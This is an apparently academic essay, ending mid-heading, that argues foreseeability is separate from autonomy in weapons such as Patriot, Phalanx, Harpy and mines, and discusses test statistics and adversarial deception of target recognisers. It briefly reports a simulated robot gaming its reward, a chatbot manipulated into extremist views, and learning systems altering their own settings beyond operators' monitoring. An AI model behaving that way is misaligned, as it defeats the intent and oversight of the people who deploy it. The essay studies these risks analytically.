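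Operators can probably intervene if they can check the machine's proposal against information it did not produce, have time to do so, know what each command will do, and can refuse without breaking their orders or drills. A remote drone pilot who watches a building for an hour and can postpone the strike often meets these conditions.

The operator of a semi-automatic Patriot may have real control when a slow aircraft approaches and other radars can help identify it. Against a fast missile, the same operator in the same mode may be able to do little more than agree with the computer. The operator is "in the loop" in both cases, so the label does not show whether the operator has real control.

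The same test applies to weapons labelled on-the-loop, where the human has less time to act. Phalanx's crew can hardly judge each incoming object in the seconds before the gun fires. Their useful decisions come earlier, when they switch the gun on, set the speed limits it uses to select targets and check which aircraft are nearby. The better the crew can anticipate what the gun will do, the better those decisions will be.

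## Reliability, predictability and foreseeability

A weapon can work exactly as its makers intended and still surprise the crew who switched it on. To see how, it helps to keep four notions apart:

- Reliability is how often the weapon does what its makers designed it to do under stated conditions.
- Predictability is how narrowly somebody who knows the design and the conditions of use could forecast the weapon's behaviour.
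- Understandability is how well a person can follow why the weapon does what it does.
- Foreseeability is how well the person who activates the weapon can anticipate its actions and effects with the information available at that time.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) instead defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This is close to foreseeability, because the test is whether people can foresee the outcome when they deploy the system.

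The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is a user's knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, and the broad sense is the user's knowledge of what will result from activating it in particular circumstances.

The narrow sense overlaps with understandability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) treats understandability and predictability as a pair. He starts from the common view that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A system could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

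### How the notions come apart

The ICRC's main example is an anti-personnel landmine. The mine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable, and anybody who knows the weight can predict what will set it off. But nobody knows who will step on it, or when. Loitering weapons that attack radars, such as Harpy, are similar. Even if Harpy never misses a matching signal and never attacks without one, its crew do not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby.

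A weapon can also be unreliable in a predictable way. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates reliability from predictability because people may be able to predict a failure. Suppose one seeker fails in every heavy rainstorm, and another fails just as often but at random. Over a wet month they are equally unreliable, but the crew of the first can avoid failures by waiting for dry weather.

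Taddeo and colleagues stress that correct outcomes can be as hard to predict as errors. Even if the designers made no mistake, a system may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. If the enemy parks a radar next to a school an hour after Harpy's launch and the aircraft dives on the radar, it has worked correctly, so a count of malfunctions would not include the strike.

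Understanding a weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what it will do. A mine's trigger is easy to understand, but that doesn't tell anyone which vehicle will come down the track. A crew may learn from long experience how an opaque recogniser behaves over familiar ground without knowing why. Article 36, the campaign group, argues that without sufficient understanding of a system "we will lose predictability". The argument is most convincing when conditions change. If nobody has tested a heat-seeking weapon against a lorry that has stood in the cold all night, someone who knows only its past record has to guess how it will perform, but someone who knows that it relies on engine heat can expect trouble.

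Predictability and foreseeability differ because the people who know a weapon best are usually not the ones who activate it. Someone who had read Patriot's test reports could have predicted an error like the one that brought down the British Tornado. The crew's training left those results out, so they were much less able to foresee it. Better training could have made the error easier for them to foresee without any change to the software.

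### The kind of target and the individual target

According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon will not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The user normally knows, however, what kind of object the weapon will look for. The table separates these questions for four of the test weapons.

| Weapon | What kind of thing | Which one | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
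| Anti-vehicle mine | Any vehicle that triggers the fuze | Unknown, unless only one vehicle uses the track | Unknown, perhaps years later | Known exactly |
| Harpy, hunting a type of radar | A radar that matches the profile | Unknown, if several may transmit | Within the flight, up to nine hours in a newer version | Somewhere in the search area |
| Phalanx, protecting a ship | A fast object on course for the ship | Whichever one arrives | While the gun is switched on | Close to the ship |
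| Small attack drone, after the pilot has marked a target | The marked vehicle | Known, barring a tracking error | Soon after the marking | Near the place where the pilot saw it |

No single grade would sum up a row. The mine is the best of the four on place and the worst on time.

Knowing the kind of target a weapon will attack is sometimes nearly enough to foresee its effects. Phalanx's crew cannot predict which missile will come, but in open sea almost anything that meets the gun's firing conditions is a threat, so the specific target hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a weapon that searches a road for rocket launchers, because one launcher may be in a field and another beside a clinic.

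The first column also overstates what the crew know. They know that the weapon searches for objects matching a stored profile, but whether a matching object is of the intended kind depends on how good the matching is and on what else is in the area.

### Launchers and lorries

A hypothetical seeker detects 95% of the rocket launchers it examines and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. If it examines every vehicle once in an area with *L* launchers and *N* lorries, it should pick out an average of 0.95 × *L* launchers and 0.01 × *N* lorries.

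| Vehicles in the area | Launchers picked | Lorries picked | Share of picks that are lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers, 1,000 lorries | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10 launchers, 100 lorries | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| No launchers, 1,000 lorries | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The machine and its two error rates are the same in every row, but slightly more than half of its picks are wrong on the busy road, compared with about one in ten on the quiet road. If the intelligence is out of date and the launchers have left, all its picks are lorries. The same arithmetic applies to the Patriot errors of 2003.

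Search time has a similar effect. If 100 lorries an hour use the road and the ten launchers stay put, extending the search from one hour to ten raises the number of lorries from 100 to 1,000, which is the change from the second row to the first.

A planner who knows the traffic can forecast the number of mistakes fairly well. If the errors are independent of one another, the seeker will usually pick between 4 and 16 of the 1,000 lorries, and it has about a 37% chance of picking none out of 100. But the planner cannot predict which lorries it will pick, so the forecast is of no use to individual drivers.

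### Where surprises come from

The calculation treats 95% and 1% as fixed. In practice, a change in the surroundings, the software or the enemy's behaviour can shift both figures, and the crew may not notice.

#### An environment unlike the tests

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise four types of vehicle in infrared video shot from 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres away. On other images from the same distances, it scored 99.6% in mean average precision, a measure that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. At 3.0 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond its training range, it scored 37.7%.

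The loss also varied by vehicle. At the longer distance, the score was 62.2% for the T-72 tank and 16.3% for a pickup truck, perhaps because the tank is bigger and hotter. A buyer who saw only the first result could not have predicted the second. The 99.6% figure probably overstates performance, because the images came from minute-long videos in which neighbouring frames look much alike.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on new military footage from France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3%. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

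These were not fielded weapons, and some of the shortfall was harmless, because a detector could lose marks for drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel. But the test was lenient in another respect. It counted tanks and civilian cars as one class, "vehicle", so a detector could have scored full marks without being able to tell them apart.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports how a single detector performed on four collections of images. Its score measured how well the pixels it marked overlapped with the real targets, with 1 being a perfect overlap. The detector scored 0.608, 0.291, 0.543 and, on satellite pictures of tiny ships, 0.001. Military developers presumably have better training data, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how any real weapon would perform. But a real weapon's score probably also applies only to the conditions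 in which it was measured.

One remedy would be for the software to detect inputs it was not built to handle and hold fire. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a method of this type on classifiers of radar images. The classifiers were less accurate when the radar looked down at about 30 degrees instead of the 13.5 to 17.5 degrees they were built for. The method flagged many of those images as unusual, but it also flagged most images in a collection that the classifiers handled well. At the unfamiliar angle, the classifier with the most warnings was also the most accurate. A weapon designed to hold fire after such warnings would often have held fire on targets it could recognise.

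UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns" because they are certain to happen, but nobody can say in advance what form they will take. Holland Michel, who also wrote that study, described the ways in which autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is a little too strong. It is easy to foresee that a camera will recognise vehicles less well from further away, but much harder to foresee without a test how steeply its performance will fall, and for which vehicles.

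#### Learned classifiers

An engineer who reads Phalanx's rules can work out what the gun will do about an object flying slightly below the set speed. Software that has learned from examples has no such rules to read. Safdar and colleagues' detector is small, but it still consists of about seven million adjustable numbers, and none of them describes a T-72.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes in the input may produce "chaotic changes in output", and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how such a model behaves. Once its engineers have frozen it, a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the *Framework* is not quite right to contrast such models with deterministic software. But people can usually learn the answer only by running the software, and they cannot run it on every image it might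 encounter. Boulanin and Verbruggen are therefore right that complex systems do only what their programming prescribes, but the people who built a system may still not know what its programming prescribes.

A system's goal, like its training examples, can lead to unexpected behaviour. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which fully met the goal. Simulation is a good place to discover such behaviour.

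How much a misclassification matters depends on what follows it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares an opaque recogniser that only identifies objects with one that can also attack them. A human still has to decide how to act on the first system's output, while errors by the second may result in "unforeseen and potentially unforeseeable mistaken engagements". The human is a safeguard only if they can tell that the output is wrong, which the Patriot crews could not.

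#### Learning after deployment

Most civilian developers stop training their software before they release it. According to the ICRC, training software while it is in use leads to more errors, and also makes it less predictable because it keeps changing in response to new data. The ICRC's example is a chatbot that users quickly led to express extremist views.

A weapon that learned in this way would come to behave in ways that its tests and legal review had not covered, and two copies of it could come to behave differently. If one had spent a month over a desert and the other over a port, a crew would need to know the history of their particular weapon as well as the model. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such systems may alter their own settings beyond what operators can monitor. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published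 by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. That seems fair for any system with a warhead, at least as long as nobody can check what it has learned before it next attacks.

Ordinary updates cause a milder form of the problem. Liezenga and colleagues trained their detectors further on civilian drone images. Their best detector's score rose from 18.7% to 25.8% on images taken from the air, but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on images taken from the ground. Engineers can catch such a change by retesting, but a crew that didn't know about the update would keep trusting the detector on ground images as much as before.

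#### Other systems

Two machines that each behave predictably can produce an unpredictable result together. A machine and an order can also do this, which is how Hawley explains a Patriot battery shooting down the F/A-18 in 2003.

The number of possible interactions rises quickly as a swarm grows. A swarm of 300 drones contains 44,850 pairs, and the drones in any pair might get in each other's way or respond to each other's movements. The ICRC calls this "an immense increase in complexity" that can lead to behaviour nobody programmed into any single robot. Testing one drone would not reveal this behaviour, and testing ten together might not either.

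An autonomous weapon may also interact with enemy systems. A study on cyber operations listed in UNIDIR (2021) warns that the interaction between these operations and autonomous weapons can multiply complexity and create new vulnerabilities.

#### An adversary who deceives the sensors

An enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for a weapon's weak points. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and notes that in war the user can assume the adversary will constantly try such tricks. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) lowered an aerial detector's confidence outdoors by placing printed patterns on or around a vehicle. However, they used an older detector and knew its inner workings completely, which an enemy rarely would.

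When an enemy uses deception, a weapon's average error rate no longer predicts the errors it makes in battle. The hypothetical seeker mistakes 1% of ordinary lorries for launchers. An enemy who finds out what those lorries have in common can build decoys that share it. If 50 decoys each have a 90% chance of fooling the seeker, it will mistake about 45 of them for launchers, and tests on ordinary traffic would not have revealed this.

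Simple weapons can also be deceived, because a rule that is easy to predict may be easy to exploit. A Harpy's crew knows which radar signals it will attack, but the enemy may also know, and a cheap transmitter that imitates the right signal might attract the weapon.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 1%. At the customary 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A weapon with a 0.5% failure rate would pass the same test about 22% of the time.

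If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which no army is likely to carry out with real missiles.

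If the failure is mistaking a lorry for a launcher, a 1% limit still allows ten such mistakes on a road with 1,000 lorries.

Independence is also a hard condition to meet. Three hundred flights over one range on one dry morning test the electronics 300 times but the weather roughly once. The limit also holds only for conditions like those tested. If Safdar and colleagues had stopped at 2.5 kilometres, no number of extra images from that distance would have revealed the drop at 3.0 kilometres.

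The ICRC points out that however many conditions testers cover, they cannot test every input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. For self-driving cars, gathering enough data on rare situations may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving. Weapons are probably harder to test, because an enemy may try to fool them, while most people on a city street are not trying to fool a car.

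Simulation supplies the numbers more cheaply, but its designers have to know which situations matter and how to recreate them. In a small-scale example of this problem, Woo and Lee found that the arrangement of patterns that worked best on the computer was not the best one outdoors. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva experts, cautioned that realistic simulations can give only indications of how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave, and that more complex ones could not be reliably tested in this way. This is right if a reliable test must prove a weapon safe. But simulations can still expose faults in a complex weapon, so the objection is a stronger reason to distrust a pass than a failure.

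### Weapon, setting and user

Foreseeability depends on what the operator knows as well as on the machine, as the seeker that picks 10 lorries out of 1,000 can illustrate. Suppose its mistakes are not random, and it picks exactly the ten lorries that carry long pipes on the roof. An operator who has read only "1% false alarms" expects about ten mistakes but cannot say where they will happen. With the same weapon, road and error rate, an operator who also knows about the pipes and has a drone overhead can identify all ten lorries before activating the weapon.

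Knowledge of the weapon and knowledge of the setting are of little use without each other. Without the drone, the second operator would be no better off than the first. Even a perfect map of the traffic does not help someone who doesn't know what confuses the seeker.

Some old weapons are reliable and predictable, and their effects are foreseeable. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why users of systems that shoot down incoming munitions can judge the effects. The weapon stays in one place, so users know roughly where it will apply force. They are beside it, so they notice when the surroundings change and can adapt or switch it off. Its target profile is fixed and simple, so they are more likely to understand what might trigger it. Of these conditions, only the target profile is a property of the software. If a ship carrying the Phalanx gun sailed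 from open sea into a busy strait near an airport, the gun's rules would not change, but the crew would have to keep track of much more before they could say what it might hit.

An army can therefore make a weapon's actions more foreseeable without redesigning it, for example by adopting the limits on use that the ICRC wants. A crew that cuts Harpy's search from nine hours to 30 minutes, over a small area that a reconnaissance aircraft has just surveyed, may know every radar the weapon could attack. Taddeo and colleagues put more weight on the user. They want rules to centre on the team of humans and machine instead of the AI system alone, and since nobody can remove all unpredictability, they propose keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practical". Both kinds of measure have drawbacks, because a short search may find nothing and crews need time to learn.

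*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, but *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) questions what "predictability" requires and considers that focusing on it is "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". The *Spotlight Session* text has a point, because an attacker can foresee a massacre and still order it. But whether a mistake was foreseeable matters a great deal for an operator who is trying to avoid hitting the wrong lorry.

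What predictability requires depends on the situation, which is probably why Holland Michel asks what level is appropriate "in any given instance of use". A manufacturer who advertises a weapon as "predictable" hasn't specified who is supposed to predict what, and where. Leaving out these details also complicates the argument over whether foreseeability is independent of autonomy, because one crew can foresee how a weapon will behave in a given mode when another crew can't.

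## Whether foreseeability is a separate dimension

Decision-making autonomy is how much people let the machine choose what to attack, when and where after they activate it. The simplest reason to think that foreseeability is different is that two crews may use the same weapon in the same mode, leaving it the same choices, while only one crew has a good idea of what it will hit.

The separate-dimension claim is that each of these can be high or low regardless of the other, so a description of a weapon in use has to give a value for both. Someone can accept this and still think that the two are related, or that only one belongs in the definition of an autonomous weapon.

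### The argument step by step

1. How much a weapon decides depends on which choices people leave to it after activation.
2. How well an operator can anticipate the result depends on what that person knows about the weapon and about the place where it will operate.
3. The operator's knowledge, or the place, can change while the choices left to the machine stay the same.
4. The choices left to the machine can change while the operator foresees the result as well as before.
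5. If each of two quantities can change a great deal while the other stays the same, neither is another name for the other.

The operator's knowledge can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a crew plan to send Harpy to hunt for radars over an area they know little about. Before launch, intelligence staff identify the only radar in the area. Harpy will search and attack just as it would have otherwise, but the crew now know what it will hit if it hits anything.

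It is harder to show that a machine can take over more of the choice without the operator losing foresight. Suppose a drone pilot's video shows a single armoured vehicle stuck on a bridge. Depending on the software, the pilot either marks the vehicle for the drone to home in on or orders the drone to attack any vehicle on the bridge. The second order leaves the choice to the machine, because the pilot has not settled what it should do if another vehicle drives up. But as long as nothing else can reach the bridge in the next few seconds, the pilot foresees the same strike at the same moment in both cases.

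People leave a choice to a machine when they give it a rule instead of a target, even if only one thing turns out to match the rule. A critic might say that a machine with only one option has no choice to make, but the number of matches depends on the bridge, not on what people left the machine to decide.

### A case for each combination

The test weapons supply an example of every combination of high and low values.

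| | Operator can foresee the result well | Operator can foresee the result poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Machine makes much of the choice | Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, facing missiles on an empty sea | Harpy, hunting a type of radar for hours over an area nobody has surveyed |
| Machine makes little or none of the choice | Remotely piloted drone, striking a parked vehicle that the pilot has watched for an hour | Unguided rocket, fired at long range towards a town the crew cannot see |

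The rocket is relevant here because its crew cannot say where it will land at long range, even though they choose the coordinates and nothing on board makes a choice. If half of all such rockets land within 300 metres of the aim point and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction, a particular rocket has only about a 2% chance of landing within 50 metres of that point. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the same point about shells, which may drift in ways nobody could foresee after firing, although no shell is "deciding" where to hit.

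Phalanx's placement can be doubted in the opposite direction. Its crew cannot say which missile will arrive, which hardly matters on an empty sea, but someone who required them to know the individual missile in advance would move Phalanx to the right-hand column. Harpy's placement depends less on how the question is worded, because its crew may not know even roughly who is near the radar it attacks.

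Each entry is a particular use of a weapon, so a different use could put the same weapon in another cell. The rocket would move left if its crew fired it into a large empty desert, and Phalanx would move right if the ship entered a strait full of low-flying aircraft. Neither change would affect how much the machine decides.

### Authors who keep the two apart

Nobody seems to have defended the claim in exactly this form, but several authors have come close.

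In *The Autonomy of Technological Systems and Responsibilities for their Use*, Sartor and Omicini (2016) divide autonomy into independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. Under architecture, they discuss whether a system adapts, whether it pursues goals, and whether it is autonomous at several levels. They call these dimensions "orthogonal", meaning one system can have very different levels of autonomy on each. Scharre and Horowitz similarly treat the command relationship, the machine's complexity and the type of decision as independent of one another.

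Both schemes support splitting up a word that people use for several things, but neither includes foreseeability as a dimension. Scharre and Horowitz mention behaviour that nobody can predict from a machine's code, but only as a mark of its complexity. This leaves out simple machines that surprise their operators, such as a mine on a road that buses have since started using.

Alwardt and Krüger came closest to a two-axis diagram when they considered the predictability of the environment as well as the degree of human control. However, they used both to decide whether a machine is "autonomous", which made unpredictability part of the word's meaning.

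In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon by limiting the operation and setting the target parameters before deployment, even if nobody can guide or override the weapon afterwards. Wood calls a system used in this way "will-extending" because it carries out what its user wanted.

One of Wood's examples is a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office to match. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood holds that the owner has simply forgotten about the colleague and still controls the thermostat, even if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning.

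Wood writes about control and responsibility, but his argument seems to need something like the claim that foreseeability is a separate dimension. A machine acting within limits set in advance carries out the user's will only if the user can tell roughly what it will do within them. The thermostat's owner may have no idea how it learned its rule, yet could easily have foreseen that a sweater would lead to a colder room. The example is favourable, though, because a thermostat adjusts one quantity in one office, while a weapon that searches a district could surprise its user in many more ways.

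*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, also by Wood, applies the idea to mistakes. If an anti-tank weapon recognises its targets reliably, its errors will be fairly predictable too, because they will mostly involve civilian objects that match its target profile, such as heavy construction vehicles. However, an operator who knows that the weapon confuses excavators with tanks may still not expect it to hit one if they don't know that there is a building site in the area.

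### Authors who tie them together

The best-known argument that autonomy brings unpredictability comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he asked who could be responsible if a robot committed a war crime, and considered its programmers first. He had in mind future machines that would act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and could revise them.

The choices of a machine that learns from experience may reflect that experience as much as its original programming. The more autonomous the machine is, the more it can choose differently from what its programmers predicted or encouraged. Sparrow considers this possibility "inherent in the claim that it is autonomous". At some point the programmers can no longer control or predict what the machine does, and it becomes unfair to hold them responsible.

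This is plausible for the machines Sparrow describes. It does not apply to Harpy or Phalanx, which make choices without learning, and he did not claim that it did. He thought existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The argument is also about what programmers can predict, whereas foreseeability is about what the person who activates the weapon can predict. An officer who watched a learning weapon operate in the same valley for a month might anticipate its behaviour there better than the engineers who built it.

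Later in the same article, Sparrow denies that autonomy consists of unpredictability, so he does not really oppose the separate-dimension claim. If it did, he argues, sending an autonomous weapon into battle would be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts a known risk that some shots will go astray and is responsible for the results. But then armies should trust a weapon less to hit the intended target the more autonomous it was, whereas people normally expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable than "dumb" ones. He also notes that randomness alone does not make a machine autonomous. A rocket with a loose fin, for example, is harder to predict than an intact one but makes no more choices.

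Sparrow holds that an autonomous machine *could* attack the wrong target, in a sense of "could" that he admits is "somewhat mysterious". A machine might be able to depart from its orders but hardly ever do so. Its officer could then predict its behaviour very well, even if Sparrow is right that the officer would not control it.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Mark Tsagas (2025) connects predictability to autonomy more directly. When considering whether targeting programs such as Israel's Lavender count as autonomous, Tsagas gives some weight to the fact that their predefined rules do not produce consistently predictable results. Yet Lavender only proposes targets, so its decision-making autonomy is low even if its lists are hard to predict.

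The ICRC points out that the user does not know the specific target, time or place of an attack. This links autonomy to foreseeability without assuming that the weapon learns. It challenges the view that the two are separate more seriously than Sparrow's argument does, because it covers simple weapons already in service.

### Does a machine's choice make the target uncertain?

An operator who has not chosen the target may still be able to know what it will be, depending on how many candidates there are and what the operator knows about them.

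Suppose a loitering weapon searches an area of sea and attacks the first ship that matches the profile of one class of enemy warship, and that it never mistakes any other ship for one of these. If eight such ships are in the area and the crew think each equally likely to be hit, their uncertainty about the target is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which means three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. When the probabilities *p* are unequal, the uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits.

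| What the crew know | Uncertainty about which ship |
|---|---|
| There is only one matching ship in the area | 0 bits |
| There are eight, and each is equally likely to be hit | 3 bits |
| There are eight, but one is probably first on the search route (93%, against 1% for each of the others) | About 0.6 bits |
| There are eight, and the crew know where each one is and which the weapon will reach first | 0 bits |

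In every row, the weapon and its rule are the same and the machine makes the choice. Only the ships and the crew's knowledge differ. Uncertainty about the *kind* of target is zero throughout, because whatever the weapon hits will be a warship of that class.

A human choice can create the same uncertainty. If an admiral sends a pilot to sink one of the eight ships and lets the pilot choose which one, the admiral also has three bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty arises because a person or machine chooses the target later, using information that the person who gave the order did not have.

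The ICRC's description is true of most uses of these weapons, though not every possible one, since armies tend to send out a searching weapon when they don't know where the targets are. Even the crew with a single ship in the area may not know when the attack will come. If it is equally likely in each hour of a nine-hour search, they have about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the hour.

Part of the objection still holds. If a human has chosen the ship, there is no uncertainty about which ship the weapon is supposed to attack. If the machine chooses among eight ships, the uncertainty can be anywhere from zero to three bits. This type of uncertainty can therefore arise only when the machine makes the choice, though it doesn't always arise then.

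A critic could use this to argue that one cell of the table is empty. If foreseeability covered only the choice of target, the unguided rocket would no longer count as unforeseeable, because it makes no choice to foresee. Autonomy and foreseeability would still differ, since Phalanx and Harpy would keep their places in the table, but they would not vary independently. Foreseeability as defined covers effects as well as choices, because it makes little difference to someone living 300 metres from the aim point whether a rocket strayed or a seeker chose the wrong house.

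Measuring uncertainty in bits also leaves out how much is at stake. If a weapon is equally likely to hit any of eight enemy warships, the uncertainty is three bits, but it need not be a serious concern. No decent commander would launch a weapon that was equally likely to hit a warship or a hospital ship, even though the uncertainty would be only one bit.

### Is unpredictability only unreliability?

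Sceptics may suspect that "unforeseeable" just means "faulty". If so, engineers could solve the whole problem by lowering the failure rate, and foreseeability would not need to be a separate dimension.

This fits some cases, such as that of the Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003. They were surprised because the system had misclassified the aircraft, and a system that made fewer such errors would also have been easier to anticipate. But the rocket that lands 300 metres from its aim point has worked as designed if its makers promised no better accuracy, and its crew still could not have predicted whom it would hit.

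Errors can also be easy to foresee. Wood describes an imaginary armed drone that attacks an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians work. The drone recognises military uniforms well but is only moderately good at recognising weapons. The attacker knows that it sometimes mistakes a mop or broom for a rifle and a telephone receiver for a pistol, and so expects it to kill three to five civilians, most likely cleaners and secretaries. The drone is unreliable in this respect, but the attacker can predict how many errors it will make and who is likely to die.

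Wood's example only has to be possible, so it still works even though Wood stipulates the numbers and real armies would rarely know a weapon's weaknesses this well. Fixing the drone's trouble with mops would make it more reliable without making the attack much easier to foresee.

### Does foreseeability belong to the user?

Listing foreseeability as a dimension of the weapon may seem a mistake because, unlike speed or weight, it is partly a fact about somebody's mind.

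The objection is correct, but it also applies to decision-making autonomy. Operators leave more decisions to a Patriot battery in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode, and they can send the same Harpy against a particular radar on one mission and against a whole type of radar on another. In both cases people change how much the machine decides without changing its design. Decision-making autonomy and foreseeability both describe a weapon in a particular use, so the objection gives no reason to drop only one of them.

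Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics of autonomous weapons look only at how reliable the systems themselves are, and treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. If even reliability needs a wider assessment, then depending on people as well as machines is not a defect peculiar to foreseeability.

Another way to answer the objection is to split foreseeability into two parts. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, Roff and Moyes included predictable technology and accurate information for the user among the key elements of meaningful human control. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for the technology, and the army is mainly responsible for the information. A government investigating why a weapon surprised its crew could check each separately.

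The objection has more force when a government is deciding whether to buy a weapon, because there is no crew or mission yet and the buyer has to imagine a standard user. The Pentagon's directive already does something like this when it requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators". A buyer could ask what a trained operator with the usual maps and intelligence could foresee in a few typical missions. The answer would be a range rather than a single grade, and it would be of little use if the army later shortened the training.

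### Distinct but correlated

Filling all four cells shows that the two notions are distinct, but they may still be related. Some short people weigh more than some tall people, for example, even though taller people are generally heavier.

Suppose analysts rated 100 uses of weapons for decision-making autonomy and foreseeability, and half scored high on autonomy. Of these, 40 were hard to foresee and 10 were easy. Of the other half, 40 were easy to foresee and 10 were hard. All four combinations would have at least ten examples, but the correlation between autonomy and foreseeability would be −0.6. Someone who knew only how much the machine decided could correctly guess whether the result was foreseeable in 80 of the 100 cases.

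These figures are invented, and no survey seems to have measured the real ones. Roff's database of 284 weapon systems records what the machines can do, which is not enough to establish what their operators could anticipate.

There are reasons to expect autonomy and foreseeability to be negatively correlated. An army that knows exactly where a target is has less need to let a machine look for one. Weapons that choose their own targets also tend to stay out longer and cover more ground, so more objects they might attack come within reach. But armies have so far used automatic modes mostly to defend against missiles, where there are few innocent objects to hit, and this weakens the correlation. If they begin to use such modes over roads and towns, the correlation will probably become stronger.

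So the objection is sound, but it limits the claim without refuting it. When Sartor and Omicini call their dimensions orthogonal, they too mean only that a system can score very differently on each. In the invented survey, a rule that used autonomy as a stand-in for unforeseeability would needlessly restrict the 10 uses that resemble Phalanx at sea and miss the 10 that resemble the rocket. Whether 20 errors in 100 are tolerable depends on what the rule does to the weapons it covers and how much harm the ones it misses cause.

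### A mine that lies in the ground for years

The anti-vehicle mine is a useful test because the machine doesn't change. Once soldiers bury it on a track, its fuze responds to the same weight for as long as it works.

When the soldiers arm the mine, they may be able to predict its first week fairly well. The front line is close, civilians have fled, and the only vehicles on the track belong to the enemy. They can predict almost nothing about the fifth year, when the war may be over and farmers may be driving to market. The effects of a single activation are therefore much easier to foresee over a short period than over a long one. A single foreseeability value for the mine would hide this difference unless it specified the time it applied to.

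Two identical mines might be laid in different places, one inside a fenced military zone that guards will patrol until engineers clear it, and the other on an open farm track. In both, the fuze determines whether the mine explodes, under which vehicle and when. But the soldiers can foresee the effects of the fenced mine much better. This supports the claim that foreseeability is a separate dimension about as clearly as any real weapon can.

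If the soldiers fit the mine with a timer that disarms it after 30 days, they can foresee its effects better, but they also leave less of the "when" to the machine. Restricting Harpy to a smaller search area likewise makes its effects easier to foresee and leaves less of the "where" to the machine. The usual limits on time and area therefore change both foreseeability and how much is left to the machine. To show that the two are separate, we have to vary the surroundings or what the operator knows, rather than compare a limited weapon with an unlimited one.

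### A human soldier

People are autonomous in a fuller sense than any weapon, yet they are often predictable. A commander who sends an experienced sergeant to hold a crossroads leaves nearly every decision to the sergeant. The commander can still be confident that the sergeant will stop lorries, let ambulances through and not shell the village. This is partly because the sergeant understands the purpose of the order.

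A machine that understood a commander's intent might be easier to anticipate than a cruder one, at least in its results if not in its methods. That would be strange if autonomy in general implied unpredictability. Definitions that require understanding and also expect unpredictable actions, as Britain's did, may therefore combine conflicting features.

Sparrow compares autonomous robots with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He grants that child soldiers need not be unpredictable, since sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. But he is troubled that nobody controls the child, who might still kill someone else.

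A commander predicts a sergeant's conduct partly by imagining what any sensible person would do, a method that fails with image-recognition software that labels a lion a library. If a sergeant and a robot had the same freedom at the same crossroads, the commander might foresee the sergeant's conduct far better. This is another case in which foreseeability varies while the amount of choice stays constant. But the comparison cannot be used to judge how predictable a future machine would be, because soldiers have shared habits, a common language and years of training that no manufacturer can assume.

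### What happens if the definition includes foreseeability

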